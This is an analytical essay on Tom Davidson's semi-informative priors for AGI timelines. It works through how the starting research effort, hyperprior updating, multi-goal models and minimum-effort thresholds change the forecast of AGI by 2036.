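The priors so far allow AGI to need any amount of research. A forecaster who believes in an upper limit can instead use a log-uniform distribution, which gives every doubling between a lower and an upper bound the same prior probability. Davidson uses one for computing power. His lower bound is the 10²¹ operations that "brain debugging" requires, and his upper bound is the 10⁴¹ operations he assumes for evolution.

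The twenty orders of magnitude between the bounds would get 5% each. Davidson sets aside 20% for the possibility that even evolution's computation is not enough, so each gets 4%. By 2020, the field had used up 2.7 of them without success. If the largest system of 2036 costs $100 million, computation rises by another 3.3 orders of magnitude, and the chance of AGI is

(4% × 3.3) / (1 − 4% × 2.7) = 15%.

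Spending $100 billion raises it to 29%.

The same calculation works for research. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI takes at most a billion researcher-years, the work of a million people over a thousand years. In the shared example, the field reaches about 76,000 researcher-years by 2020, so 13.7 doublings remain before the limit. The field completes 2.4 of them between 2020 and 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 2.4/13.7, or 18%, for all four starting efforts.

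R₀ drops out because the failures eliminate every possibility below the present total, however many there were, and the remaining ones still have equal shares. Under Davidson's prior, by contrast, each failure also lowers the forecaster's estimate of the chance that the next doubling will succeed. With a firm upper limit, that chance rises with every failure, since the answer has to lie in a shrinking range.

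The difficulty is now in choosing the upper limit of the range. Raising the limit to ten billion researcher-years lowers the forecast to 14%, and raising it to a trillion lowers the forecast to 10%. Reducing it to ten million raises the forecast to 34%. Evolution suggests an upper limit for computation, but nobody has found a comparable guide for researcher-years.

Reserving some probability for an answer beyond the limit brings R₀ back. If q is the reserved share and K is the number of doublings between the 2020 total and the limit, the chance of AGI in the next m doublings is

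(1 − q) · m / (K + q · n).

Each failed doubling now counts as only a fraction q of one. With 20% of the probability reserved for efforts beyond a billion researcher-years, the forecasts for the four starting efforts are 11.4%, 11.9%, 12.3% and 12.8%, so a thousandfold change in R₀ moves the result by about 1.4 percentage points. Davidson's computing-power version also changes little. Making its lower bound a thousand times smaller would reduce his 15% forecast by only about half a point.

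In a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how to prioritise research, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers problems whose difficulty we can't place even within a factor of ten. He suggests defining these as problems where, before starting work, someone would have put no more than 30% of the probability in any tenfold range of difficulty, although he allows that the figure could be higher or lower. He expects the probability curve to be smooth on a logarithmic scale and probably to have a single peak.

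A log-uniform distribution meets the 30% condition if its bounds are at least three and a third orders of magnitude apart. The range from 96 researcher-years to a billion spans about seven orders of magnitude, so each gets about 14% of the probability. But a log-uniform distribution cuts off abruptly at both ends, unlike Cotton-Barratt's smooth curve, so it is best seen as an approximation to the middle of such a curve.

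His condition also tests the other priors. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, and with one virtual success the first tenfold rise has a chance of 3.3/(β + 3.3). That is 15% with β at 18.2, which easily passes, but 77% with β at 1 and close to 100% with β at zero. To stay below 30%, β has to be at least 7.7. The forecast for 2036 is then at most 9% with R₀ at one researcher-year, 12% at 96 and 15% at 1,000. So anyone who was truly unsure in 1956 of the order of magnitude should discard the priors for which the starting effort matters most.

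In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefits of work on such a problem often grow in proportion to log(R) plus a constant. For a log-uniform prior the constant is −log(R₀), so the formula depends on a starting effort even when it doesn't mention one. The starting effort matters less for the value of an extra piece of work, which he works out by comparing what would happen with and without it. If everyone already knows that past work has failed, the comparison depends only on the present total and the upper limit. The post *beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds a simple model on the same distribution. In this model, the effort that the rest of the world will make anyway lies somewhere between the two bounds, so a little more work always has some chance of being what solves the problem.

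The starting effort, R₀, also stops affecting the forecast if the forecaster knows the chance of success per doubling and never revises it, which amounts to assuming an unlimited number of virtual successes. At Davidson's central value, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 12% for any starting effort. The total effort needed follows a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a problem needs more than a given amount of work falls by the same proportion each time that amount doubles. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Cotton-Barratt's *how to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why anyone should expect difficulty to follow such a distribution. Davidson objects that, with an unchanging chance, a forecaster would be exactly as hopeful about the next year after 10,000 years of failure as at the beginning.

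### Averaging over several starting efforts

Historical estimates of R₀ run from one researcher-year to thousands, so a forecaster may prefer to keep several values and average the resulting forecasts. For R₀ values of 1, 10, 96 and 1,000, this gives 7.7%. Averaging the values of R₀ first is a mistake because the largest value dominates the mean. In this example the mean is 277, which gives a forecast of 8.4%.

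The weights over several priors, which Davidson calls a hyperprior, also have to change with the evidence, as they do when a forecaster combines start dates. Davidson shows this with an imaginary red button. Alex gives equal weight to two theories, that each press makes a sound half the time and that the button never makes a sound. If he never changes the weights, he gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound, and so a 42% chance that three presses in a row are silent. This contradicts his belief that there is a 50% chance the button is always silent. Each silent press should have raised his confidence in the second theory.

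The table applies the method to R₀, with β at 18.2 and a starting weight of 25% on each value.

| Starting effort (R₀) | Chance it gave to no AGI by 2020 | Weight after 2020 | Forecast for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 researcher-year | 53% | 21% | 6.5% |
| 10 researcher-years | 59% | 23% | 7.2% |
| 96 researcher-years | 65% | 26% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 researcher-years | 74% | 30% | 8.9% |

Updating raises the combined forecast slightly, to 7.8%, whereas Davidson's updates usually lower the result. When he gives equal weight to first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 in the calendar-year count, updating reduces the forecast from 9.5% to 5.4%, because the priors that made AGI more likely by now also make it more likely soon. A smaller R₀, by contrast, means more failures so far, which makes that record of failure more surprising, but it gives a lower forecast.

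When β is 1, the effect is larger. The weight on 1,000 researcher-years rises from 25% to 38%, and the combined forecast from 17.6% to 19.1%.

A forecaster can use the absence of AGI in 2020 to infer how much research people did before 1956 only if they think the chance per doubling is the same whatever the starting effort was. A forecaster who instead fixes the chance over the first century at 25% learns almost nothing about R₀, since the weights stay between 24% and 26%. For most people, the evidence about R₀ should come from the history of the field. If a method shifts the weights a lot, that is a sign that β needs another look.

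Uncertainty about β should be handled the same way. Suppose a forecaster combines the four values of R₀ with the three values of β that correspond to first-year chances of 1/100, 1/300 and 1/1000, and weights all twelve combinations equally. The average forecast is 7.9% before updating and 6.8% after. It falls because updating lowers the weight on the most optimistic β from a third to 20% and raises the weight on the most pessimistic one to 46%, which outweighs the small shift towards large values of R₀. The twelve separate forecasts range from 3.0% to 16%, mostly because of β. With β fixed at its most pessimistic value, changing R₀ moves the forecast only from 3.0% to 3.5%.

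### The forecast if there is no AGI by the end of 2026

All of these figures assume only that nobody had built AGI by 2020. Moving that date to the end of 2026 requires a separate judgment, because people dispute whether the strongest systems of 2026 already meet Davidson's definition of AGI. The rest of this calculation assumes that they don't and that no system will by the end of the year.

At 11% growth, six more failed years add 0.9 of a doubling to n and take the same amount from m. The central case becomes

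1.5 / (18.2 + 10.5 + 1.5) = 5.0%.

The denominator is still 30.2, because it includes all doublings up to 2036, past and future. The forecast therefore falls in proportion to the time remaining, from 8.0% with sixteen years left to 5.0% with ten. Most of that drop comes from the shorter period rather than from learning that AGI is hard. Over a full sixteen years from the end of 2026, the chance is 7.7%, only slightly below the original 8.0%.

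| Prior | R₀ = 1 | R₀ = 10 | R₀ = 96 | R₀ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 18.2 | 4.1% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| 45% chance of AGI in the first century | 3.4% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| 25% chance of AGI in the first century | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| β = 1 | 7.7% | 9.2% | 12% | 16% |
| β = 0 (time-invariant Laplace) | 8.1% | 9.8% | 12.5% | 17% |
| Log-uniform up to a billion researcher-years, 20% reserved beyond | 7.4% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.4% |

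Averaging the first row with updated weights gives 4.9%. Davidson anticipated a calculation like this, suggesting that a reader who thought the state of AI in 2021 ruled out AGI for five years could assume none by 2025. That assumption lowers his overall estimate, which also counts calendar years and computing power, from 8.0% to 4.6%. Under the same assumption, counting only research doublings gives 5.5%.

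The dispute over whether present systems are already AGI can easily affect the forecast more than the starting effort, R₀. Someone who gives a 10% chance that AGI already exists, and a 5.0% chance that it arrives by 2036 if it doesn't, gets a 14.5% total chance of AGI by 2036. Moving R₀ from one researcher-year to a thousand changes that total by about 1.3 percentage points.

### Beside other forecasts

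*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, compares Davidson's approach with "inside-view" models, which start from technical details such as the computation AGI needs or the trend in AI performance. Davidson's approach generally gives longer timelines, although the gap narrows a good deal under some of the settings in the figures above. In the central case, if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the field needs another 28.7 doublings to reach even odds, which steady growth would complete in 2217. The total by then would be 64 trillion researcher-years, or about 8,000 years of work by everyone now alive, so in practice the model gives AGI less than an even chance of ever arriving. The same calculation gives 2074 with β at zero and R₀ at 1,000, and 2069 with a log-uniform prior and a firm limit of a billion researcher-years.

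In the review, the method is useful mainly as a check on inside-view models, which may all share the same mistakes, because Davidson's priors rest on the record of technology in general. But his isolated observer may not use the achievements of AI systems or the opinions of AI researchers, so the 5% for 2036 would be the same if AI systems in 2026 were far less capable.

Davidson says that his approach stops being useful when the excluded evidence is reliable and informative enough, just as nobody needs a prior for a phone's release date once its maker has announced it. In 2021 he thought some of this evidence lowered the chance of AGI in the next few years, because systems were still far from human performance at tasks such as running a company or doing scientific research. Other evidence raised the chance for the coming decades, since surveys of AI researchers and his colleague Ajeya Cotra's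 estimate of the computation required both gave higher chances than his own. Five years later, the gap between AI and human performance needs to be reassessed, and he meant his figure as a starting point for such adjustments.

Suppose a forecaster judges AI's progress up to 2026 to be five times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. The 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, then becomes odds of 5 to 19, or 21%. Starting from the 4.1% for one researcher-year gives 18%, and starting from the 5.6% for a thousand gives 23%. If the forecaster judges the progress to be only twice as likely, the 5% rises to 9.5% instead of 21%.

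## Whether the earliest doublings could have produced AGI

Counting doublings gives every failure equal weight as evidence, including those from the first few years of research. The reader who told Epoch AI that AI never had a clear-cut first trial disagrees. The reader argues that for any specific invention, "the earliest attempts had essentially zero chance of complete success", and that later attempts did little better until inventors understood what the invention depended on, after which success was close to inevitable. The reader's example is the electric light bulb, which no number of ancient Greeks could have made. Humphry Davy made a wire glow with an electric current in the early nineteenth century, and dozens of working designs came before Edison's lamp of 1879.

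The objection starts from the claim that an invention is impossible until certain theories, materials and tools exist. While any of them is missing, an attempt fails however easy the remaining work would be, so its failure is as uninformative as the absence of AGI in 1930. If AI research in the 1950s lacked any of these, its failures are not evidence about the 2030s, and a model that counts them gives too low a forecast. The problem is especially serious for a model that counts doublings. If the field started with one researcher-year, the first decade contains 7.5 of the 16.2 doublings up to 2020, but only 10 of the 64 calendar years.

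Another commenter answered that Edison tried thousands of plant fibres as filaments, each with about the same chance of working. The first reader replied that this search was a short stretch at the end of a long history. That seems right, and the count for AGI has to cover the whole history.

The objection is weaker when it concludes that, because early research could not have succeeded, its failure taught us nothing. That follows only for a forecaster who knew at the time that the prerequisites were missing. Someone in 1956 who gave a 10% chance that everything needed was already available would have learned from ten years of failure that it probably was not. The early chances should therefore be low, but not necessarily zero, and Davidson agrees. He calls it unrealistic that his basic model makes AGI more likely in the first year of research than in any other, and he thinks AGI had a larger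 chance of appearing in 1970 than in 1957.

### Several goals that all have to succeed

To address this, Davidson proposes a "conjunctive" model, in which AGI requires achieving several independent goals. He compares it to forecasting that people will find a unified theory of physics, land on Mars and put up a building over a kilometre tall. A sensible forecaster would estimate the probability of each separately and multiply them. For AGI, the goals may be abilities (driving, teaching, consulting) or breakthroughs (good memory, good planning, learning from few examples).

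Each goal gets its own prior of the usual kind. With one virtual success, a single goal has a chance of n/(β + n) of success within n trials, so the chance that all k goals succeed is

(n / (β + n))^k.

Davidson keeps the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25% however many goals he adds, because he already allowed for AGI's many parts when he chose 1/300 as the first-year chance. Each goal therefore has to be easier when there are more of them. The first-year chance for each goal rises to 1/100 with two goals, 1/60 with three, 1/30 with five and 1/17 with ten.

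With two goals, the chance of AGI in the first year is about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 300 in the one-goal model. The yearly chance overtakes the one-goal model's after 33 years, peaks around 2026 at about 1 in 290, and then falls slowly.

The table gives his forecasts for 2036, with a column for each first-year chance in the one-goal model. These runs count calendar years from 1956, not doublings of research.

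| Number of goals | 1/50 | 1/300 | 1/1000 | 1/3000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Two | 14% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 15% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 0.7% |

(The last entry breaks the pattern, but the formula gives 0.9% there, so the dip is probably an approximation in his calculation.)

The forecast rises because the 25% is fixed, so any probability removed from the 1950s and 1960s moves to later decades, including 2020 to 2036.

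In the two-goal case, the forecaster's only evidence in 2020 is that at least one goal is unfinished. The model then gives a 56% chance that exactly one goal is left and a 44% chance that both are. The chance of finishing by 2036 is 8.9% if one goal is left and 0.8% if both are, for a weighted average of 5.4%. With 100 goals, about four-fifths of the forecast comes from the 29% chance that only one goal is left.

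Adding more goals makes almost no difference. As the number of goals grows without limit, the chance of AGI within n years approaches 0.25^(100/n), and the forecast for 2036 approaches 7.0%. This limit is a Fréchet distribution, which Davidson lists among the distributions he had not explored but that might give reasonable results.

He reports that the yearly chances differ by less than a factor of two after about 35 years, and the formula supports this at 1/300. Even with unlimited goals, the yearly chance reaches half the one-goal figure after 30 years, passes it about a decade later, and is never more than 86% above it.

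However, that agreement depends on which period the forecaster holds fixed. The next table shows the 1/300 case for three periods, calculated with the formula.

| Period whose total chance stays fixed | One goal | Two goals | 100 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 years (14%) | 4.2% | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| First 100 years (25%) | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| First 500 years (63%) | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.9% |

Davidson says in a footnote that fixing the chance of AGI over the first 50 years produces a smaller boost than fixing it over the first 100, but the formula gives a larger one. If a model allows almost no chance of AGI before the 1980s, a forecaster who sets the chance by 2006 at 14% must assume that it rises steeply, and the rise continues after 2006.

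With a first-year chance of 1/1000 and 100 goals, fixing 500 years lowers the forecast for 2036 from 1.5% to 0.1% and gives AGI only a 0.5% chance of arriving in its first century. Davidson thinks nobody should be confident of this, because serious fields have often reached their ambitions within a century. He still thinks it deserves some weight, so he raises the weight on AGI being impossible.

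### Steps that have to come in order

In the conjunctive model, researchers can work on every goal at once. But some goals may have to wait for others, just as nobody could test light bulb filaments before there was a steady electric current. Davidson also tried a sequential model, in which each step begins only when the previous one is finished and at most one step can finish per trial. With ten steps and yearly trials, AGI cannot arrive before the tenth year.

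The sequential model has no simple formula for many steps, so he simulated it. It keeps the early chances low for longer than the conjunctive model does and raises the later ones by more. With ten steps, the yearly chance exceeds that of the one-goal model after about 50 years, and from then on the two stay within a factor of roughly two of each other. For two steps, integrating over the date the first is finished gives a 5.5% chance by 2036, compared with 5.4% for two goals pursued in parallel.

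The agreement again depends on fixing the chance over the first century and on not knowing how many steps are done. Davidson would also reject a sequence so long that, in 1956, it ruled out AGI by 2020.

Both models also assume that the parts are independent, so succeeding easily at one goal is no evidence that the others are easy. Davidson admits that this assumption is fairly unrealistic, but argues that it needs to hold only approximately, and only for two of the goals. If all the goals were equally hard for the same underlying reason, the one-goal model would be right.

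### Low early chances and the starting effort

The formula stays the same when doublings replace years, except that n counts doublings. In the shared example, with 96 researcher-years at the start and 11% growth, the central β of 18.2 gives a 45% chance of AGI in the first century and an 8.0% chance by 2036. If the 45% is held fixed, requiring two goals raises the chance by 2036 to 9.5%, and requiring 100 raises it to 11.4%.

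The model raises the forecast by making the early failures less surprising. The first doubling, which ended in August 1962, had a 5.2% chance of producing AGI with one goal, 1.4% with two, and about 1 in 80,000 with 100. A forecaster therefore learns less from its failure as the number of goals increases.

Increasing the starting effort has much the same effect as adding a second goal. After 9.6 failed doublings, the two-goal model gives the next doubling the same chance as a one-goal model with 4.4 fewer failures. Removing 4.4 failures requires a starting effort about twenty times as large, roughly 2,000 researcher-years instead of 96. The field's total reached that figure in 1985, so starting the count then, with β unchanged, would do the same. Forecasters who have already chosen a large R₀ or a late start date because the early field had no real chance of producing AGI would correct for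 this twice if they also added goals for that reason.

A conjunctive model still needs a sensible R₀. With two goals, the chance per doubling peaks after 5.2 doublings, which is in 1990 if the count starts at 96 researcher-years. If the count starts at one researcher-year and the prior for each goal stays the same, the peak comes at the end of 1958, because the ten founders complete five doublings in less than three years. The period of low chances would then end before the field had done 40 researcher-years of work, which is earlier than anyone who raises the objection has in mind.

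### No chance below a minimum effort

A forecaster who fully accepts the objection can set a minimum effort, T, and assign no chance of AGI to any doubling below it, as Davidson does for computing power with "brain debugging". The count then starts at R₀ or T, whichever is larger.

The table gives forecasts for four thresholds, all with a starting effort of one researcher-year, the smallest used so far. One column of forecasts keeps β at 18.2, and the other keeps the chance of AGI in the first century at 45%.

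| Threshold (researcher-years) | Year the field reaches it | Failed doublings that count | Forecast for 2036, same β | Forecast for 2036, same first century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.2 | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 1962 | 9.6 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 1979 | 6.3 | 9.0% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 2000 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 15.6% |
| 50,000 | 2015 | 0.6 | 11.4% | 23% |

With a threshold of 10,000, raising R₀ from one researcher-year to 1,000 changes either forecast by about a tenth of a percentage point. Work done before 1956 still belongs in the total, but makes up little of it by the time doublings start to count. Doubling the threshold now removes one failure, as doubling R₀ did without a threshold.

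If forecasters start counting from the least research that could have produced AGI, they don't need to estimate how much research people had done by 1956, but they can't look up that minimum in any archive.

The choice of threshold matters most in the last column, where the whole 45% is assigned to the doublings after the threshold. That column is closer to Davidson's practice, because his comparison technologies probably had slow beginnings too, and their success rates include those slow years. A forecaster can still reject the column by arguing that AGI needs unusually many prerequisites, which is a reason to lower the 45%.

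A sharp threshold is hard to believe, since the chance would jump from zero to its highest value in one day. Uncertainty about T smooths the jump. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to thresholds of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, keeps the first-century chance at 45% in each case, and updates the weights on AGI not having arrived by 2020. The combined forecast is then 11.6%, close to the 11.4% from the model with 100 goals.

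The same approach works for the near future. In the forum discussion of his *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson says that ruling out AGI until the end of 2028 cuts his overall estimate from 8% to about 4%. Counting research doublings gives 4.0% if the years to 2028 are treated as failures and 4.2% if they are not, which is the right treatment if AGI had no chance of arriving in those years. Nearly all of the fall comes from the shorter time remaining.

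### Whether the inputs drive the forecast

Davidson's broadest reply is that the trial model hardly matters. In an appendix, he argues that his results come from how hard AGI seemed at the outset, how strongly the failures count against it, and how fast research and computing power will grow. If these stay fixed and only the shape of the distribution changes, he expects the chance of AGI by 2036 to change by less than a factor of two.

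The conjunctive model is his main example. He also compares his prior with two others that start from the same first-year chance. One keeps the yearly chance constant however many failures there are, and the other spreads the probability evenly over the years. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the forecasts are 4.2% for his prior, 5.2% for the constant chance and 5.3% for the even spread. With 1/100, they are 8.9%, 15% and 16%, so the gap is already close to his limit.

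The reply rests on the sound idea that a forecaster who thinks AGI had a 25% chance of arriving between 1956 and 2056, and who has no reason to single out any decade, can't put very much or very little of that chance between 2020 and 2036. But the 25% alone is compatible with any forecast for 2036 from zero to 25%. The constraint also depends on not singling out a period, a condition Davidson makes explicit. He would not think it reasonable for someone deeply uncertain in 1956 to say that a particular part of the next century was especially likely or unlikely to bring AGI.

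The objector claims to have a reason for doing that. Someone who believes that AGI was impossible before the field had done 50,000 researcher-years of work gets 23% instead of 8%, nearly three times as much. The model with 100 goals and a fixed first 50 years gives 9.9% instead of 4.2%, more than double. Davidson calls his argument inconclusive, and these cases suggest that his factor of two is a fair guide only for forecasters without views about prerequisites.

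Davidson is more convincing when he warns that too much optimism about the 1950s can make forecasts for the 2030s too pessimistic. Suppose again that a forecaster gives 20% to AGI being impossible and, as Davidson does in the forum discussion, puts the other 80% on Laplace's rule. The failures up to 2020 then raise the chance of impossibility above 90%, and the forecast for 2036 is below 2%. Replacing Laplace's first-year chance of 1/2 with 1/100 raises that forecast to 6.3%.

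### Goals known to be unfinished

All of these models assume that the forecaster has no idea how many goals or steps remain. In the two-goal example, learning that only one goal is left would raise the 5.4% to 8.9%, and learning that both are left would cut it to 0.8%.

Davidson works out an example in which the forecaster knows the number of unfinished goals. Each goal has a first-year chance of 1/2, as in Laplace's rule, and researchers have tried and failed to reach it every year since 1956. Each goal then has a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of being reached by 2036. If the goals are independent, the chance of reaching all of them by then is the product of their individual chances.

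| Goals known to be unfinished in 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Chance of AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

Adding two goals cuts the forecast for 2036 by a factor of about 25, even though every goal has the most optimistic prior he considers. No choice of R₀ in the shared example has nearly as large an effect. The longer forecast falls much less, because another century leaves plenty of time to achieve each goal.

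The result doesn't depend on the total number of goals. If AGI had needed a thousand and researchers had reached 997 of them, the forecast would still be 0.8%. Davidson presents this as a sign that the independence assumption is aggressive, since most people who had watched 997 successes would expect the last three to be easier than this forecast implies.

He keeps the calculation in an appendix because his isolated observer can't know which goals are unfinished. Anyone who uses it for a current forecast has to judge which abilities AI still lacks and whether progress on one would bring the others closer, and both judgments are contestable.

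A forecaster must also decide when work on each goal began. Davidson suggests that it may be more plausible to forecast with several goals that researchers have pursued for only about five years, though he did not model this. By the same formula, a goal with a first-year chance of 1/2 and five failed years has a 73% chance of completion within the next sixteen years, and three such goals have a 38% chance of all being completed. Recent goals therefore give a low forecast only if each one is hard. If the first-year chance is 1/100, the chance of completing all three falls to 0.2%.

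In a count of doublings, each goal would need its own starting effort, which is harder to estimate than one for the whole field. Errors in these estimates also multiply when the goals are combined. If the two goals in the shared example are both known to be unfinished, raising R₀ from one researcher-year to 1,000 increases the chance of reaching each by 2036 from 9.3% to 15%. The chance of reaching both rises from 0.9% to 2.2%, a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.4 in the one-goal model with β at 18.2.
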